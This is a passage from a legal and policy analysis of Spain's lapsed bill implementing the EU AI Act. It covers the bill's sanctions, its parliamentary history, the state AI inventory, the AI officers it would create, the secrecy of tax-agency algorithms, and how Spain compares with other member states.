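Deployers label deepfakes for the people who see them. Providers of generative systems have a separate duty to mark the output in a form that software can detect. This duty is in Article 50(2) of the AI Act, but Article 17.1(b) of the bill cites Article 50(1), which requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The 2025 draft had the right paragraph, so somebody probably copied the reference from the line above. (The bill contains at least one other slip of this kind: Article 31 refers to Article 39 for company successions, which are in Article 41.)

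A court might overlook the mistaken reference to Article 50(1), because the bill describes the marking duty correctly. A company facing a large fine would still argue that the offence as written cannot exist, since failing to mark an image does not breach Article 50(1). Correcting the one wrong digit in the reference would remove this argument.

### Withdrawal, time limits and correction

As well as imposing fines, the authority may withdraw, disconnect or prohibit a dangerous AI system. The earlier draft made this automatic for prohibited practices and for offences in which a system had caused a serious incident. Its statement of reasons called this a "new digital right" and compared it to the right to be forgotten. The bill makes withdrawal optional and requires the authority to show that the system poses an unacceptable or serious risk. Its statement of reasons no longer describes withdrawal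 as a right.

The new rule is better, although people harmed by a system may see it as a retreat. Under the draft, a single fatal incident could have forced an authority to switch off a diagnostic system that thousands of patients depended on, even after the provider had repaired the fault.

The authority can also impose provisional measures before it reaches a decision. The bill keeps most of those in the draft but no longer lists destroying a system among them. In urgent cases the authority may impose the measures before opening the case, for no more than three months. If the system runs critical infrastructure, the authority must first consult the national centre that protects it.

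The authority has five years to pursue a very serious offence, three for a serious one and one for a minor one. For a continuing breach, this period starts only when the breach ends. Once a case is open, the authority must decide within eighteen months, or nine for a minor offence. If it misses the deadline, the case lapses, but the authority can open another while the limitation period is still running. A company that ignores the final decision faces further fines, each up to 10% of the original and at least a month apart.

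Under Article 38, the authority may give a company a deadline to correct a minor offence. A company that meets the deadline and admits liability receives a formal warning instead of a fine, and AESIA does not publish the warning. The ministry cites such measures as proof that the law puts correction before punishment and protects small firms. The draft also let small and medium-sized firms correct serious offences if they compensated anyone they had harmed. The design studio could therefore have avoided a fine under the draft by adding the missing label, but it cannot do so under the bill, which lets companies of every size use the procedure but only for minor offences.

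### Why public bodies pay no fine

If a ministry, a town council or a court breaks the rules, the authority declares the offence, issues a warning and orders the body to correct it, but cannot impose a fine. Article 99(8) of the AI Act lets each member state decide how far public bodies can be fined, and Spain already treats them similarly under data protection law. The usual justification is that a fine would only move public money from one budget to another, and the people who depend on the service would bear the cost.

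The argument for exempting public bodies from fines is fair for a hospital or a benefits office but weaker for public companies that compete with private ones. The exemption covers any "entity of the public sector", which the bill does not define, so the state broadcaster could apparently receive a warning for an unlabelled deepfake that would cost a private channel millions in fines.

Without fines, enforcement depends largely on whether officials face consequences. Under the draft, if managers had ignored technical reports or earlier orders, the decision would reprimand the holder of the post and appear in the official gazette. The AEPD wanted to add a closed list of disciplinary offences for the staff responsible. The bill instead bars the authority from singling out individuals. If the body ignored earlier orders or reports, the authority must record this in its decision and may tighten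 the corrective measures. It can also refer the case to the department in charge of personnel, which decides whether to open disciplinary proceedings.

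## From public consultation to Congress

None of these offences and fines is in force, because the bill never became law. It had spent fourteen months with the government and four in Congress when, in early October 2026, the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called a general election for 29 November. The dissolution of parliament ended every pending government bill. *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario* (Caballero, 2026), an article for the public broadcaster RTVE, listed AI regulation among the measures that would not pass.

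### Fourteen months inside the government

The hearing on the 2025 draft closed on 26 March 2025, and the cabinet approved the rewritten text on 26 May 2026. The 14-month gap was possible because the urgent procedure sets no deadline for a ministry to revise its own draft.

Several advisory bodies reported on the text, including the state's lawyers, the AEPD, the CGPJ, the Economic and Social Council and the Council of State, the government's highest advisory body. Most of their opinions are hard to date exactly. *Enmiendas al Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso* (2026), the amendments that the tax advisers' association AEDAF proposed to Congress, gives reference numbers that place the lawyers' report in 2025 and the AEPD's in 2026, so the AEPD reported at least nine months after the hearing closed. A cabinet committee on economic affairs also reviewed the text, and the ministries of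 finance, agriculture and industry asked for changes.

The statement of reasons published by the Congreso de los Diputados mentions many comments from citizens, companies, civil groups, judges and academics, as well as meetings with trade associations, but does not report what any of them wanted.

### Four months in Congress

On 8 June 2026 the *Mesa* sent the bill to the Committee on Economy, Trade and Digital Transformation and gave deputies the ordinary period of fifteen working days, until 30 June, to propose amendments. The official bulletin published the text on 12 June.

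The dossier that the Congreso de los Diputados compiled in August mentions no hearing, committee report or vote after the referral of 8 June, and no party's amendments. The chamber had probably extended the 30 June deadline for amendments. Discapnet's *El CERMI reclama que la futura ley de inteligencia artificial garantice* (2026) reports that CERMI, the national federation of disability organisations, sent its proposals to the parliamentary groups in late July, which would have had little point if the deadline had passed.

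Such extensions are common. Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, reported in *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) that 89 government bills and 220 other legislative proposals were pending at the dissolution. Most had been blocked or abandoned in committee, with amendment periods lasting months or even years.

The AI bill also needed an absolute majority, although only three parts of it are organic law. These are Article 21.3, on real-time identification by police, Article 28, on minor offences by deployers, and the third final provision, on AESIA's role in elections. Because the final vote covers the whole text, the ordinary-law provisions, including the list of authorities and the fines on companies, needed an absolute majority too.

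The government probably did not have those votes. López-Carrasco (2026), in *Qué pasa con las leyes pendientes tras convocarse elecciones*, pointed out that the government had not managed to present a state budget since the 2023 election. A technical law required by the EU may attract deputies who would reject a budget, but nobody tested this.

A new government could lower the voting threshold for the rest of the law by putting the three organic parts in a separate bill. It would lose little, since Spain has no procedure for authorising real-time identification and AESIA's role in elections would have to wait for the agency's reform anyway.

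### How the text could return

Government bills do not survive a dissolution. As Civio explains, Congress will debate a lapsed text again only if someone refiles it, and it then has to go through the whole procedure from the start. A few other proposals do survive. El Plural's *La herencia recibida del 29-N* (2026) counted fourteen: two reforms of regional statutes, five initiatives from the regions and seven from citizens.

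The new Congress must meet within 25 days of the election, so by 24 December. A caretaker government may not submit bills, so the cabinet can send the text back only after Congress has voted in a prime minister. A parliamentary group could file it earlier as its own proposal. If the new cabinet kept the text largely unchanged, it could probably reuse the existing opinions and avoid another fourteen months of preparation.

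A decree-law would be faster. The government can adopt one in cases of "extraordinary and urgent need", and it immediately has the rank of a statute, but it lapses unless Congress approves it within thirty days. The constitution bars decree-laws from changing the electoral system or affecting fundamental rights, so the organic parts could not take this route. The rest perhaps could, but the government would have to explain why a gap that opened in 2025 had since become urgent.

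### What the delay costs

Spain should have been able to fine companies for breaching the AI Act's bans since August 2025, but it still cannot. A later law will not allow fines for earlier breaches, because the Spanish constitution forbids punishing conduct that was not an offence when it took place. If a call centre used software to read its employees' emotions throughout 2025 and 2026 and switched it off the day before the law took effect, no authority could fine it under that law. If it kept the software running, the authority could punish only its use after the law took effect.

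Other laws cover part of the gap. The AEPD can already act against a banned system that processes personal data unlawfully, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover under EU data protection law. That gives it a strong case against the call centre, or against a company that builds a facial recognition database from online photographs. Product safety authorities can remove a dangerous toy from the shops. Protection is weakest against manipulation, because the harm comes from the system's effect on people's decisions and its use of their data may be lawful.

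Meanwhile, AESIA can advise companies but not fine them. People who have suffered harm can rely on the AI Act in a Spanish court, at their own expense. The European Commission can bring proceedings against a member state that fails to appoint its authorities or set penalties. This would put pressure on the Spanish government, but it would not punish companies that ignore the bans.

*El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (de la Serna, 2026) reports that new transparency duties took effect in August 2026. They include the duty to label deepfakes, and they widened the gap between the AI Act's requirements and Spain's power to enforce them. The November election was therefore Spain's first general election under the labelling rule, but no Spanish authority could fine anyone under the AI Act for an unlabelled deepfake of a candidate.

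### The new EU dates

Spain's delay matters less because the EU has postponed many of the AI Act's other duties. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the digital omnibus on AI, amends the Act to make it simpler to apply. Under the original timetable, the duties on high-risk systems in listed fields such as hiring and migration would have begun on 2 August 2026. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 set 2 December 2027 as the latest starting date for these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. De la Serna described the amended Act as having reached general application with its main safeguards postponed.

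Most of the offences in the Spanish bill concern high-risk systems, so for now they would rarely apply. Spain has time to get that part right, but it needs to act sooner on the bans and the labelling duty.

Anyone who files the bill again will have to add the ban on sexual deepfake systems and check the rest against the amended Act. The bill defines nearly every offence by citing an article of the Act, so a change to one of those articles changes the Spanish offence or leaves it with nothing to punish.

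The bill would take effect the day after publication, so it contains no transitional dates for the offences. This is legally harmless, since nobody can breach a duty that does not yet apply. But a small company that reads only the Spanish text could conclude that it must comply at once. A short table of dates would prevent this mistake.

### An inventory of the state's AI systems

The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública listed an inventory of AI systems used in administrative procedures among the 2026 bill's additions. Article 12 requires state bodies to provide relevant, up-to-date information on their use of AI. For each system, the inventory would list at least the provider, the deployer, any other company involved in marketing it, and the system's category. A later regulation would specify who keeps the inventory and what else it includes.

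The inventory would be useful to someone who suspects that a program helped to reject their application for a state grant, because it could confirm that the program exists and name its maker. But the minimum content does not include the program's purpose, the data it uses or the results of any test for bias.

According to AEDAF, the agriculture ministry asked for information on explainability and bias, and the digital ministry refused because it did not intend to rework the EU's register of high-risk systems. That answer is weak because the bill states that the inventory has a different purpose from the EU register, and a citizen can do little with a supplier's name and a category.

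The exceptions are broad:

- systems for military, defence or national security purposes, or for running critical infrastructure;
- systems still in research, testing or development;
- anything directly or indirectly related to the cybersecurity of state systems;
- cases where publication could conflict with the limits in Spain's transparency law;
- systems that detect fraud or protect the integrity of benefits and contributions, or whose publication could increase the risk of attack or misuse, if the body duly justifies this.

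Keeping the workings of a fraud detector secret is reasonable, since people who know its thresholds can stay just below them. Leaving the detector out of the inventory is harder to justify. A system that wrongly flags people on benefits as cheats can do them serious damage, and they would have no public entry where they could learn that the system exists.

The inventory would also cover only the central state and its agencies. The government left out the regions, which run most of Spain's schools, hospitals and social services, because they organise their own administrations. Enforcement would be weak even within the central state. The offences in the bill all concern the AI Act, so a ministry that failed to register a system would not commit an offence.

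### An AI officer in every state body

Each state body would also have to appoint an AI officer (*delegado de IA*) to develop internal policy and see that its systems meet the rules. The officer would advise on assessments of discriminatory bias and of effects on fundamental rights. The officer would have to be a career civil servant or a permanent employee with technical and legal knowledge of AI.

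The AEPD asked the government to specify how independent this person would be. The government left the matter to a later regulation, to give ministries flexibility in organising themselves. AEDAF objects that the tax agency could appoint the head of its own IT department, who would then check systems that department had commissioned.

AEDAF's amendment copies the protection that data protection officers already have. The AI officer would take no instructions on supervisory work, could not be dismissed for doing it, and could not also design, buy or run the systems. These requirements are modest and follow a tested model, and Congress could write them into the law without dictating how each ministry arranges its staff.

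### Secret algorithms at the tax agency

The sharpest dispute over the state's own AI concerns the first final provision, on the secrecy of the tax authority's anti-fraud systems. Under Article 12, the inventory includes these systems "where applicable", but omits any information that would make it possible to know, reproduce, infer or evade them.

Much of this secrecy is older than the bill. A 2007 regulation on tax inspection already keeps the computer tools that select taxpayers hidden from those taxpayers and from bodies outside tax administration. The bill would give this rule statutory rank and extend it to any algorithm or AI system used against tax fraud. The bill's lapse therefore leaves the 2007 rule in place.

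AEDAF uses the government's impact report to reconstruct how the wording came about. The finance ministry repeatedly tried to remove tax systems from the inventory. The digital ministry refused twice, arguing that the limits in the transparency law were enough, and the present wording came later. It looks like a compromise between the two ministries: tax systems stay in the inventory, but their entries may contain almost nothing.

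The warnings that AEDAF cites against the secrecy clause are mostly general comments on opaque algorithms. The state's lawyers had suggested rules on AI in taxation that would provide legal cover, guarantees and limits, and the clause may be the government's attempt to provide the legal cover. The lawyers also cited the Supreme Court's BOSCO ruling, which gave Civio access to the source code of a program that decides who receives a discount on electricity bills. They read it as requiring interests to be weighed case by case when algorithmic transparency is limited, and the clause does not provide for this.

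The constitution gives the courts control over the administration and no statute can remove it, so AEDAF's fear that the clause could shut out judges seems exaggerated. The practical problem is that someone who doesn't know about a program has no reason to ask a judge to examine it. For example, a program might give a self-employed plumber a high risk score, and an inspector might open a case without anyone telling the plumber about the program.

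The association's amendments address this in several ways:

- The tax authority would have to justify each refusal in a public report.
- It could not withhold information from courts, tax tribunals or supervisors, who would see sensitive details under a duty of confidentiality.
- The taxpayer's file would have to record the system, its version, the date, the result and what the official did with it.
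- The inventory would cover tools that select people before a procedure formally opens, and tools that only support an official's decision.

The amendment on early selection closes a gap in the inventory, which covers systems that take part in administrative procedures. The tax authority could argue that its selection tools run only before any procedure begins. The government could reply that Article 12 has a separate rule for tax-fraud systems, which would make no sense if all of those systems were outside the inventory, but one extra clause would settle the question.

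AEDAF accepts that the thresholds and weightings should stay secret, so the two sides are closer than its language about immunity suggests. Its demand for access to source code calls for caution, because its members would gain professionally from knowing more about how the agency selects their clients. But that interest doesn't justify hiding that a system exists, what it is for or which office runs it. France already requires its administration to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them and, on request, to explain the main rules the algorithm applied.

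### Requests for stronger rights

CERMI wanted the law to do more for people with disabilities. According to El Derecho's *El CERMI reclama que la futura ley de IA garantice los derechos* (2026), it asked for complaint channels, registers and explanations of algorithmic decisions that everyone can use and understand. It also wanted disability organisations to take part in supervision, the sandboxes and the governance of AESIA, and public bodies to buy only accessible systems that outsiders can audit. It was particularly concerned about software that penalises people whose body, speech or behaviour differs from the norm, such as a video interview tool that gives a low score to a candidate with a stammer.

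The government answers requests of this kind in general terms in the statement of reasons, which presents the law as adding no requirements beyond those of the EU AI Act. The bill does make it a minor offence for a provider to breach the Act's accessibility rules for high-risk systems. It also involves authorities that protect fundamental rights in the sandboxes where relevant, but does not provide for disability organisations to take part.

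The government's argument is a valid objection to new duties on companies, which could fragment the EU market, but not to accessible complaint forms or a seat on an advisory body. The government had itself gone beyond the EU regulation with the inventory and the AI officers.

Three days after the text's publication, ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that Spain's highest data protection authority was also worried about it. The headline included a call for society to be vigilant.

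### Germany, Italy, France and Ireland

Germany was ahead of the other countries covered in the August dossier of the Congreso de los Diputados. Its law of 28 July 2026 names the authorities, provides for sandboxes and sets penalties. It also takes account of the EU's July amendments, because the drafters worked from the text that was about to be adopted. Italy passed a general AI law in September 2025 that left the details to government decrees. Its cabinet approved a draft decree on 10 June 2026 and sent it to parliament for an opinion on 3 July. France put its provisions into a broad bill on EU law, and the version that the Senate passed at first reading would let the government adopt the necessary measures itself. In August Spain was therefore roughly level with Italy and France, and with Ireland on penalties, though Ireland had already named its authorities. Spain lost that position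 when the dissolution sent its text back to the start.
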